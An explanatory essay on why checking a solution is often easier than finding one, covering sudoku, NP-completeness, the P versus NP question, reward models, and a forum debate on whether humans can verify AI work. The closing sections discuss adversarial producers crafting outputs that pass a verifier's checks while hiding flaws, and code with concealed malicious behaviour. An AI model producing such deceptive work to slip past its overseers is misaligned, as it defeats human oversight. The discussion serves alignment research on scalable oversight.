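# Why checking a solution is easier than finding one, and what this means for telling an AI what users want

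## What is the difference between checking a solution and finding one?

For many tasks, judging a proposed solution takes much less work than producing one. Someone stuck on a crossword clue will often see at once that a friend's suggestion fits. Computer scientists have studied this difference since the early 1970s, mostly in puzzles and mathematical problems. Researchers who work on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, call it the verification-generation gap. It also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because a common way of training these systems depends on it. People judge what a system produces, and training pushes the system toward results they judge to be good, so nobody has to write out instructions or demonstrate the task.

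### A four-by-four sudoku

In the smallest ordinary sudoku, every row, column and outlined two-by-two block must contain each of the digits 1 to 4 exactly once (NRICH, *Mini-sudoku*). The puzzle below on the left comes from *The Mathematics Behind Sudoku*, a note on a University of Florida website. Its solution is on the right.

```
1 . 3 .        1 4 3 2
. . 1 .        2 3 1 4
4 . . 3        4 1 2 3
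. 2 . .        3 2 4 1
```

A solver has to work out where to begin. The bottom-left block is a better place than the right-hand end of the second row, where the printed digits only narrow the cell down to a 2 or a 4. The block already has a 4 and a 2, so it lacks a 1 and a 3. The third row has a 3 at its far end, so the 1 must go in the block's empty cell in that row, and the 3 goes below the 4. The third row is now 4 1 _ 3, so the missing digit is 2. The bottom row lacks a 1 and a 4. The third column already has a 1, so the 4 goes in that column and the 1 goes in the corner. The top half can then be filled in the same way.

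Checking a filled grid is much duller, because the procedure is always the same and calls for no ideas. The checker looks for a repeated digit in each of the four rows, four columns and four blocks, then makes sure the six printed digits haven't changed. One repeat is enough to reject the grid.

Ten empty cells with four possible digits each allow 4¹⁰ fillings, or 1,048,576, and only one of them passes. The same Florida note also works through a standard nine-by-nine puzzle with 50 empty cells. This puzzle allows 9⁵⁰ fillings, roughly 5 followed by 47 zeros, while the number of groups to check grows only from 12 to 27. A good solver never goes through the fillings one by one, because each deduction rules out huge numbers of them, but it still has to find those deductions, which the checker doesn't need to do.

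### Candidates, criteria, generators and verifiers

A *candidate* is a proposed result, such as a filled grid, an answer, a plan, a proof or a program. The *criterion* is the condition a candidate must meet, or the score it gets. When the criterion is a yes-or-no test, φ(x) stands for the test applied to candidate x. For the small sudoku, φ(x) is true when x keeps the printed digits and repeats nothing within a group. A *generator* produces candidates, and a *verifier* decides whether a candidate meets the criterion. Either can be a person, a program or a model.

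In the *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a solver and a verifier as functions. The solver takes a problem and returns a solution, while the verifier takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns 1 or 0. The verifier therefore starts with a proposed solution, which the solver has to produce.

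A verifier can use the wrong criterion. *The Mathematics Behind Sudoku* suggests checking that each row, column and block adds up to 10, the sum of the digits 1 to 4. This is quick, but a verifier that checked only the sums would accept 1 3 3 3 as the top row of the puzzle above. A bad candidate that the verifier accepts is called a *false positive*.

### Choosing, judging and producing

"Checking" can mean two different tasks, choosing the better of two candidates or judging one candidate by itself. Producing a candidate is a third task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares the three by imagining a perfect performer of each and asking which of the other tasks that performer could also do.

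A perfect judge could always choose, by judging each option in turn and picking the one that passes. A perfect chooser could not always judge, because in the version of choosing that Chandak and colleagues define, one of the options is guaranteed to be right, so the chooser has no way to report that a lone candidate is wrong. A perfect producer could also judge, at least when there is exactly one right answer, by producing that answer and comparing it with the candidate. Using a judge to produce an answer takes much more work. If S is the set of all possible candidates and A the set of correct ones, drawing candidates at random and submitting each to the judge until one passes takes |S|/|A| tries on average, which is about a million for the small sudoku.

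Choosing between candidates is also easier than judging one alone when quality is a matter of degree. Suppose a verifier gives each candidate a score f. To choose a over b, it needs only f(a) > f(b). To accept a by itself, it needs f(a) > δ, where δ is the pass mark, so the scores have to be right in absolute terms. A teacher who marks every essay ten points too high still ranks the essays correctly, but passes some that should fail. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trace this distinction between relative and absolute scores back to older systems for storing facts. When training a language model to write fiction, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, have the judge compare stories in pairs, because a comparison is informative even when nobody could say how good either story is.

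Treating choosing among options as the same task as checking an answer can make the gap between checking and finding look larger than it is. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the right option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options where guessing gives 10%, it scored 41%. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 83%. In one chemistry question, the correct option, 0, stood out because it was the only one without a unit. Cues like that help a model choose an answer but not produce one, so a high multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model can check answers in general.

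### What "easier" can mean

The most exact way to measure the difference between checking a solution and finding one is to count computing steps. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), John D. Cook, a consultant and mathematician, gives the standard example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Confirming a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible. The difference can also be measured by the money or equipment needed. Cook notes that for some optimization problems, a large computer can find the best solution along with extra information that lets a phone confirm it.

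In ordinary work, hours of labour and skill matter most. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. But the layperson can judge only what they can see, not whether the site stores passwords safely, so the size of the gap depends on how much the criterion includes. Finally, a learner may need fewer training examples to recognise good results than to produce them. Motwani and colleagues cite a reason from statistical learning theory: a simpler family of functions can be enough for a verifier, and simpler families take fewer examples to fit.

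These measures can give different results for the same task. A nine-by-nine sudoku of medium difficulty takes a person 30 minutes to an hour, according to *The Mathematics Behind Sudoku*, and a computer program almost no time. The gap between solving and checking is wide in human hours, but it hardly matters in computer time at this size because both take so little. Anyone claiming that checking is easier therefore needs to specify the measure and who or what is doing the work.

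Another way to measure the gap between checking and finding is to hold effort fixed and compare quality. Motwani and colleagues define the gap for a language model using the quality of its responses, scored from 0 to 1. Let G be the average quality of a single response, and let V be the average quality of the response that the same model picks out of several of its own. The model has a gap if V − G > 0.

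For two responses, they prove that the gap is the product μν. The factor μ is the average difference in quality between two responses, and ν is the judge's accuracy at picking the better one, minus 0.5, with larger differences in quality counting for more. If a model's stories are equally likely to have quality 0.4 or 0.8, G is 0.6. Two stories differ half the time, by 0.4, so μ is 0.2. A perfect judge has ν = 0.5, and the gap is 0.1. A judge that is right three times in four has ν = 0.25, and the gap shrinks to 0.05. If all the stories were equally good, the gap would be zero no matter how accurate the judge was. This measure tests choosing between responses, and a model could do well on it without being able to tell whether any one story is good enough.

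### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Researchers use one name for several different things, according to Davidson and colleagues, who distinguish three kinds of gap, each with its own cause.

The *factual* gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. A person or a language model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly and still fail on "What is the capital of France?" Psychologists have long studied the same difference in human memory. For a language model, answering yes or no is a choice between two short answers, while recall requires building the answer piece by piece from the whole vocabulary, with a chance of error at each step. Part of this advantage comes from the format, since random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce "Paris". Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy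 of a verifier that always gives the more likely reply. If users propose a wrong answer one time in ten, that verifier is right 90% of the time, so a useful one has to do better. Plausible wrong answers are also harder to reject, as "London" is compared with "Banana".

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much easier it is for a model to check a fact than to supply one. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and found that verification helped more in mathematics and logic than in questions of knowledge. They argue that verifying a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as supplying it. The two views are compatible, because a model may recognize a half-learned fact without being able to recall it, but can do neither with a fact it never learned. The first case fits what Davidson and colleagues saw when they taught models invented facts.

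The sudoku and Cook's prime numbers are examples of the *computational* gap. The verifier can test the conditions one after another, while the generator has to satisfy all of them together, and the number of combinations multiplies with every empty cell. This gap doesn't depend on memory, since the puzzle and its rule already contain everything the solver needs. No one has proved that finding is harder than checking for sudoku and other NP-complete problems, because the proof would need P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly. The claim by Davidson and colleagues that finding is "provably harder" than checking for many such problems is therefore too strong for the NP-complete ones.

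Motwani and colleagues' example of the *aesthetic* gap is that people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone write it. They suggest this is because judging compresses a long text into a simple verdict, while writing means searching an enormous space of possible texts for one that is both compelling and original. This is partly the same as the computational reason, but in the aesthetic case nobody can write φ(x) down. That makes the gap harder to measure, because one judge's choice can only be checked against another judge's. In their experiments to establish the gap, Motwani and colleagues used the verdict of a stronger language model as the standard of quality.

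### Policies, rewards and reward models

Training uses a verifier's judgments to improve a generator, usually through reinforcement learning. A *policy* is the rule by which an AI system chooses its next action. In a language model, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. A *reward* is a number that scores what the system did. In *reinforcement learning*, the system attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a reward, and the training program adjusts the policy to make the choices behind the better attempts more probable. If four attempts at a mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the program makes the two correct attempts, which scored above the average of 0.5, more likely and the other two less likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often work out the reward by comparing the answer with a known one or by running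 the code. It cannot do this for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers collect people's judgments, typically about which of two answers is better, and train a second model to predict them. A *preference model* is a function that represents how much a user would like an outcome, or which of two outcomes the user would prefer. A *reward model* is a preference model that developers have learned from people's judgments and use to train an AI system. In that training, the policy is the generator and the reward model is the verifier.

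### Two questions

How general is the gap? Sudoku has a short and exact rule, and most of what people want from an AI system does not.

Someone who has a criterion for recognising a solution may still have nearly all the work of finding one left to do. Newell and Simon showed this with chess. Recognising checkmate is simple, but no person or machine had a method that would always produce the moves leading to it. In their words, "Move generators there are; winning move generators there are not." Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player, but they still choose moves by searching ahead and estimating which positions are promising. Similarly, an AI system with a perfect model of what a user wants could use it to score any outcome, but would still have to find the actions that lead to a good one.

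## What do NP-complete problems show about the gap?

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. It turns the claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one into an exact mathematical question, which nobody has yet answered.

Complexity theorists look at how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size of its input, n, such as the number of cells in a sudoku or towns on a map. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps isn't polynomial. When n = 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish n³ steps, which is a million, in about a thousandth of a second. It would need about 40 trillion years to finish 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰.

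*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a *certificate*, extra information that lets a verifier confirm the answer in polynomial time. Every problem in NP has the form "does an x exist for which φ(x) holds?", where φ is quick to evaluate. For sudoku on grids of any size, the question is whether a given grid has a solution. The certificate x is a filled grid, and φ checks its rows, columns, blocks and printed digits.

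Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier that can solve the problem quickly doesn't need the certificate. No one knows whether NP contains any other problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, most researchers think it does, which would mean P ≠ NP.

### The Hamiltonian cycle problem

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. A *Hamiltonian cycle* is a tour along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. Consider a graph made of two triangles, ABC and DEF, joined by an edge from B to D and another from C to E. Does this graph have a Hamiltonian cycle?

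A has only two edges, so a tour has to use both A–B and A–C. Adding B–C would close the loop after three vertices, so the tour has to leave the first triangle by B–D and C–E. The same reasoning at F completes the tour A–B–D–F–E–C–A. Someone who receives this tour as a certificate can check it without that reasoning, by making sure that each vertex appears once and looking up six edges.

Without the edge C–E, the answer would be no, because a tour that crossed from B to D would have no other way back. This proof is short, but it depends on the shape of this graph. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every graph without a tour, and the definition of NP doesn't require one.

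With 20 vertices, checking a tour means looking up 20 edges. Once the starting vertex is fixed, the other 19 can go in any of 19! orders. Each tour appears twice among these, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 possible tours, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Going through them all at a billion per second would take nearly two years.

In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that is faster than trying every ordering of the vertices. It builds a table in which each entry records whether some path from the starting vertex visits exactly a given set of vertices and ends at a given one of them. The program starts with small sets and extends them one vertex at a time. This saves work because two paths that have visited the same vertices and ended at the same place can continue in the same ways, whatever order they took. The method needs about n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 vertices that is about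 420 million, which a computer can do in less than a second, but for 100 vertices it is still about 10³⁴.

The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the problem of pairing n men with n women so that everyone gets a willing partner, given a list of who is willing to date whom. For n = 20 there are 20! possible pairings, exactly 40 times the number of tours on 20 vertices, yet this problem is in P. A program can start with any partial pairing and repeatedly look for a chain of swaps that makes room for one more couple. If no such chain exists, no larger pairing exists either. This takes roughly n³ steps, or 8,000 for 20 couples. Nobody has found a comparably fast method for finding Hamiltonian cycles.

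### Reductions and NP-completeness

A *reduction* is a fast way to translate any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If problem X reduces to problem Y, a fast method for Y also gives a fast method for X, because we can translate an instance of X into an instance of Y and solve that. Y is therefore at least as hard as X, apart from the time the translation takes.

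The usual starting point is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that every problem in NP reduces to a satisfiability problem of this kind.

They described the verifier as a logical formula. A verifier is a program that runs for polynomially many steps on a memory of zeros and ones. The formula has a variable for each memory cell at each step. A cell's next value depends on only a few other cells, so short clauses can express the program's rules. One more clause requires the final output to be "yes". The formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate makes the verifier accept.

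From there, researchers can pass hardness on from problem to problem. Take the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k vertices that all have edges to one another. To translate a 3-SAT formula into a graph:

1. Draw three vertices for each clause, one for each of its terms.
2. Draw an edge between two vertices if they come from different clauses and don't contradict each other, as "x" and "not x" would.
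3. Set k to the number of clauses.

Suppose the clauses are (x or y or z), (not x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or not z). The graph has nine vertices, one for each term in each clause. The vertices for x in the first clause, y in the second and "not z" in the third are all connected, so they form a clique of size 3. Making x and y true and z false satisfies the formula. In general, a clique of the required size contains one term from each clause, with no two contradicting each other, and every satisfying assignment gives such a clique. A fast method for finding cliques would therefore give a fast way to solve 3-SAT and, through 3-SAT, every problem in NP.

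A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. In 1972 Karp listed 21 such problems, including clique and the Hamiltonian cycle problem, and by the end of the decade the list had grown by hundreds (Fortnow, 2009). For example, the reduction from 3-SAT to the Hamiltonian cycle problem uses pieces of graph that a tour can cross in only two ways, one for "true" and the other for "false". A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them and prove P = NP.

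### Judging partial solutions

P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems, while the gap concerns finding solutions. *Self-reduction* connects the two. Imagine an oracle, a device that instantly answers one kind of question, here whether a given graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. If a graph has one, someone can use the oracle to find it. They delete an edge and ask again. If the answer is still yes, they leave the edge out, and if it is no, they put it back. After they have tried every edge, only the edges of one Hamiltonian cycle remain.

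On the two triangles, this takes eight questions. Deleting B–C or D–E leaves the answer at yes, so those edges stay deleted. Deleting any of the other six changes the answer to no, so we keep those six, which form the tour. A graph with 20 vertices has at most 190 edges, so 190 questions are enough.

A different oracle might check only whether a finished tour is valid. If the person using it can't see the graph, and the graph has a single tour, each rejection rules out one candidate, and finding the tour takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ attempts on average. The first oracle, by contrast, guides every decision along the way because it checks whether a partial solution can still succeed.

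This comparison doesn't prove P ≠ NP, because a real solver is given the graph and can use the whole definition of φ, not only φ's output on each candidate. In the pairing problem, that information is enough to make finding a solution fast. The P versus NP question is whether it is always enough.

The oracle also has to answer a question that narrows the search. A computer can tell in polynomial time whether a number is prime, but learning that a number isn't prime doesn't reveal its factors. An oracle that could tell us whether the number has a factor between 2 and any chosen limit would reveal them, because each answer could halve the remaining range. For the product of two 1,000-digit primes, about 3,300 questions would be enough.

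### Where P versus NP stands

Quanta Magazine reported on 3 December 2026 that P versus NP was still open. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results that one of its models had produced. P ≠ NP was not among them, and Aaronson (2026) remarked in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category* that this was "surely not for lack of trying".

Researchers believe that P ≠ NP largely because more than fifty years of searching have produced no fast method for any NP-complete problem. These problems come from many unrelated fields, and a fast method for any one of them would prove that P = NP. But researchers have been wrong about some details of how hard these problems are. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow explained that the field relies on unproved assumptions of hardness because it lacks the tools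 to prove them. He expected that nobody would soon disprove these assumptions, which included the strong exponential-time hypothesis.

That hypothesis was disproved in October 2026, along with the weaker exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which held that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI published a proof first, then Anthropic. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm replaces the n in the exponent with a multiple of n·log log n/√(log n). A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler proof.

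The improvement is large in theory but tiny in practice. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the new formula doesn't halve the exponent until n has 78 digits. The running time is still far above any polynomial, so the refutation narrows the known gap for 3-SAT without closing it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says the refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

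A proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including those that don't search at all. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow gives a deliberately silly example, the claim that a graph contains a clique of size k whenever two numbers calculated from its table of edges, at positions given by two primes, differ by more than 1/k. The claim is false, but a proof has to exclude it and infinitely many other strange claims. One commenter objected that Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem is simple, even though it also rules out infinitely many algorithms. Another replied that Turing had to show that no algorithm succeeds in any amount of time, which is easier than showing that none succeeds within a time limit.

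Failed proofs often go wrong at this point. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article that claimed to prove P ≠ NP by showing that satisfiability requires exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the article's argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for the problem.

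### Why VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle the question

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the *determinant* and the *permanent*. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the permanent adds up every product that takes one number from each row and each column, while the determinant subtracts half of these products instead of adding them. Gil (2026) calculates a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450 for the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9 in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*.

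An n-by-n table has n! such products, but a standard method, Gaussian elimination, computes the determinant in polynomial time. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the permanent, though one would help count solutions to the pairing problem. If the table has a 1 where a man and a woman are willing to date and a 0 where they aren't, each product is 1 if the corresponding pairing suits everyone and 0 if it doesn't, so the permanent counts the successful pairings. Finding one of them is quick, but Valiant proved that counting them all is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

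The two classes are defined by *algebraic circuits*, calculations that start from variables and constants and use only addition and multiplication, reusing earlier results freely. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the definitions. VP contains the families of polynomials, with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, that circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP contains sums of the form

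f(x) = Σ g(x, e), taken over all strings e of m zeros and ones,

where g is in VP and m is polynomial in n. The resemblance to NP lies in the 2ᵐ strings. A problem in NP asks whether at least one of exponentially many candidates passes a quick test, while a polynomial in VNP adds up a quickly computed quantity over exponentially many strings.

The permanent is in VNP, and the new proofs show that it isn't in VP. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for it needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c above zero, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but they are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses, so the number of operations needed is still uncertain.

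Besides adding and multiplying, an ordinary computer can split a number into bits and combine them with AND, OR and NOT. The proofs don't rule out a fast method that does this. Gil concludes that P = NP would now require such a method for the permanent. This goes too far, because nobody has shown that P = NP would make counting solutions fast.

Fortnow illustrates how much weaker algebraic circuits may be than logical ones. Deciding whether some input makes a two-layer circuit of ANDs and ORs output true is NP-complete. But deciding whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero is easy by testing it at random points, because a polynomial of moderate degree that isn't zero everywhere is rarely zero at a random point. He adds that even the logical counterpart of VP ≠ VNP, which the new proofs don't imply, would be weaker than the claim that NP problems have no polynomial-size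 circuits.

Experts disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP now is. Fortnow wrote in June 2026 that he didn't expect one in his lifetime, partly because the problems AI had solved by then fell far short of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions that includes P versus NP. That argument is much weaker now, because Anthropic's AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another problem on the list, in November. His technical argument has held up better. Researchers still have no way to handle the full power of polynomial-time computation, and after the VP ≠ VNP proofs he still called the question "far out of reach for man or machine".

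Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP only to 96% after those proofs. A day later, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". OpenAI had just proved that multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n^(9/4) steps and no fewer. Aaronson had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. OpenAI's result is a reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't supply the method that Fortnow says is missing.

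### Hard cases and typical cases

A proof of P ≠ NP would show only that no polynomial-time method solves *every* instance of an NP-complete problem. Many instances are easy. If every vertex in a graph is connected to at least half of the graph's vertices, a Hamiltonian cycle always exists and a program can find it quickly. Among random 3-SAT formulas, the hardest tend to have about 4.3 clauses per variable, the ratio at which formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. The theory also concerns how running time grows with problem size, so P ≠ NP would have no direct consequence for nine-by-nine sudoku, whose size is fixed.

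Programs called SAT solvers exploit the easy cases. A typical solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values that guess forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backs up. One failure can then rule out a huge number of candidates. Reductions, which theorists use to prove that problems are hard, also let engineers translate scheduling or chip-design problems into formulas and give them to the same solver.

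Donald Knuth's textbook on satisfiability describes solvers far more efficient than anyone had thought possible before 2000, and Knuth writes that "a theoretical understanding is still far from adequate" (quoted in a comment on Aaronson's *Introducing some British people to P vs. NP*). A problem's NP-completeness is therefore weak evidence that the instances people meet in practice will be hard.

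Encryption with a randomly chosen secret key is secure only if nearly every key is hard to find, and P ≠ NP wouldn't ensure that. Some encryption relies on factoring, which is in NP but hasn't been shown to be NP-complete. A fast way to factor would break that encryption without settling whether P equals NP.

Accepting a worse solution doesn't always make the search easier. Suppose a long list of equations has a solution that satisfies 99% of them. Each equation fixes the difference between two unknowns in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a certain size. Scoring a proposed solution only requires counting the equations it satisfies. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026, states that for a large enough clock, even finding a solution that satisfies 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time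 method can always find one. The gap between checking and finding can therefore persist when solutions are scored and even a very low score is enough.

### What P = NP would mean

If P = NP, then for any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, a polynomial-time method would find a solution whenever one exists. Finding a solution could still take longer than checking one, but the gap would have a limit. For example, checking a proposed set of 20 couples takes 20 lookups, while finding one takes thousands of steps, though both tasks are fast. A method that solved an NP-complete problem in n¹⁰⁰ steps would prove P = NP but would be too slow to use.

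Knuth suspects that polynomial-time methods for satisfiability exist but that people can never know them. If they exist, though, in one sense we already have one. In 1973 Levin described a procedure that runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter programs more time, and checks all their outputs with the verifier. If any program finds solutions in polynomial time, so does Levin's procedure, because that program is among those it runs. But the procedure could be slower by a huge constant factor, about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if the fast program is 1,000 bits long.

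Levin's procedure needs a verifier it can run, and P = NP would make finding a solution fast only when the condition φ is precise and quick to evaluate.

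## When is checking as hard as producing, or harder?

NP-complete problems illustrate the gap between checking and finding well, but they are a biased sample, because a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. Someone who studies NP and concludes that checking is generally easy has therefore assumed the conclusion. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), a short post on an alignment research forum. The theory supports only the claim that, in Wentworth's words, "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

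Some problems in NP, such as the pairing problem, are easy to solve as well as to check. P ≠ NP would show only that others are hard to solve. It would not show how many of the tasks people care about have easily checked solutions.

### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts (eventually stops). A producer can write one line that prints "hello". A verifier has to decide whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

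In one version of Turing's argument, we suppose that a program H could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H's output indicates. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

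A single short program can also be very hard to judge. A few lines of code can try every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n above 2, and stop if aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that no such numbers exist. Mathematicians did not prove this until 1994, and only the proof confirmed that the program would run forever.

If a program halts, a verifier can confirm this by running it for long enough. Programs that don't halt are harder to check, because even after a billion steps an endless program can look just like a slow one.

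Some commenters on Wentworth's post objected that the halting example compares two unlike tasks. A person solving a sudoku and a person checking it start from the same puzzle, but in the halting example the producer can write any halting program, while the verifier must handle whatever program it is given. One commenter made the objection precise by distinguishing between producing any one x that meets a condition φ and deciding, with no extra information, whether an arbitrary x meets it. The first task can be trivial even when the second is impossible. If the producer had to list *every* x that meets φ, checking would no longer be harder than producing, because a verifier could produce the same list and compare.

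The objection is right about sudoku, but much ordinary work gives the producer this freedom. Many different designs would satisfy a client who wants a secure website, so the contractor can pick one they understand. A reviewer has to judge whatever code the contractor delivers.

### Could the verifier redo the work?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, replied that P ≠ NP deserves more credit. Kosoy's argument fixes a yes-or-no problem and allows any proof system, meaning any procedure for checking certificates that is sound and complete. A sound system never accepts a certificate for a false claim, and in a complete one every true claim has a certificate. Under these rules, checking can't be harder than producing:

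1. Take any proof system S₁ and a method A that finds a proof in S₁ whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.
2. Define a second system, S₂, in which the only certificate is a blank page.
3. To check a claim in S₂, run A and accept the claim if A finds a proof.

S₂ is sound and complete because S₁ is, and checking a claim in S₂ takes about as much work as producing a proof in S₁. Kosoy calls this part trivial, since it only restates that every problem in P is also in NP. The substantial claim is that some problems have a proof system in which checking is fast, but none in which finding proofs is fast.

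The argument is correct, but it doesn't apply to the halting example. Rerunning the method that produced the "hello" program only gives the verifier the same program again, which doesn't help check a different one. The argument also doesn't guarantee that checking takes less effort than producing, because a verifier who redoes the producer's work spends as much effort as the producer did. A client who doesn't know the contractor's method can't check the work this way.

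For some tasks, the obvious way to check the work is to redo it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* describes a common expectation that checking takes about as much effort as producing, because the checker has to retrace the producer's steps. This is roughly true of a long count. If someone reports that a logical formula has exactly 3,417,202 satisfying assignments, nothing in the number itself can be tested, so a checker with no other information may have to count again.

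The producer can make checking easier by supplying evidence. Another commenter pointed out that "does this program compute this function?" is unsolvable in general, while "is this a *proof* that this program computes this function?" is easy to answer. To show that a loop halts, a programmer might include a note explaining that n is a positive whole number, that it gets smaller on every pass, and that the loop ends when n reaches zero. The client can follow this note without running anything, and can return any program whose note is missing or too hard to follow. Checking is then easy again, but the producer has to write a proof as well as a program.

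### Sending back the unclear cases

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems from human judgments, objected that a user seldom needs to judge every possible candidate. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a producer can make a twelve-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and settling exactly what "tall" means, but a user who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a user who asked for a program that halts can refuse one that halts only if ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction.

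Let A be the set of candidates that meet φ, and let E be the subset that the verifier can easily *see* meet φ. A verifier who accepts only members of E has no false positives. They reject some good candidates, but this matters little if the producer can find a member of E about as easily as a member of A. This is true for halting programs, because a program with no loops or recursion always halts, and anyone can see that it has none.

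Programmers already work this way. Many websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it's hard to tell harmless HTML from harmful HTML. They offer a visual editor or a simpler notation instead, which makes it much easier to ensure that a post is harmless.

Christiano agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but thought that a correct claim to have found one is usually easy to confirm. The person who found the hole can name the input that triggers it, and anyone can try that input. People overseeing an AI system could therefore have other AI systems search its work for flaws, and check only the flaws those systems report. Christiano had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly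 once someone had pointed them out.

### Adversaries and unnoticed flaws

Sending back unclear cases works only if bad candidates look unclear. Wentworth answered that an adversary would search for candidates that pass the verifier's tests and also fool the verifier's own judgment. The verifier would then receive candidates that look like members of E but aren't.

Christiano had cited everyday experiences, for example that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth distrusted these too, because reviewers and investigators don't have to catch everything. If missing an error meant a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers. People also tend to outsource the tasks whose results they can check, so everyday life is a biased sample in the same way as NP.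 Christiano replied that if including an error meant death, nobody would be competent to *write* papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Whether that chance is enough surely depends on how much damage one missed flaw can do.

Christiano asked for an example of a software vulnerability that is still hard to confirm after someone points it out. Wentworth answered that even if such cases were common, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare.

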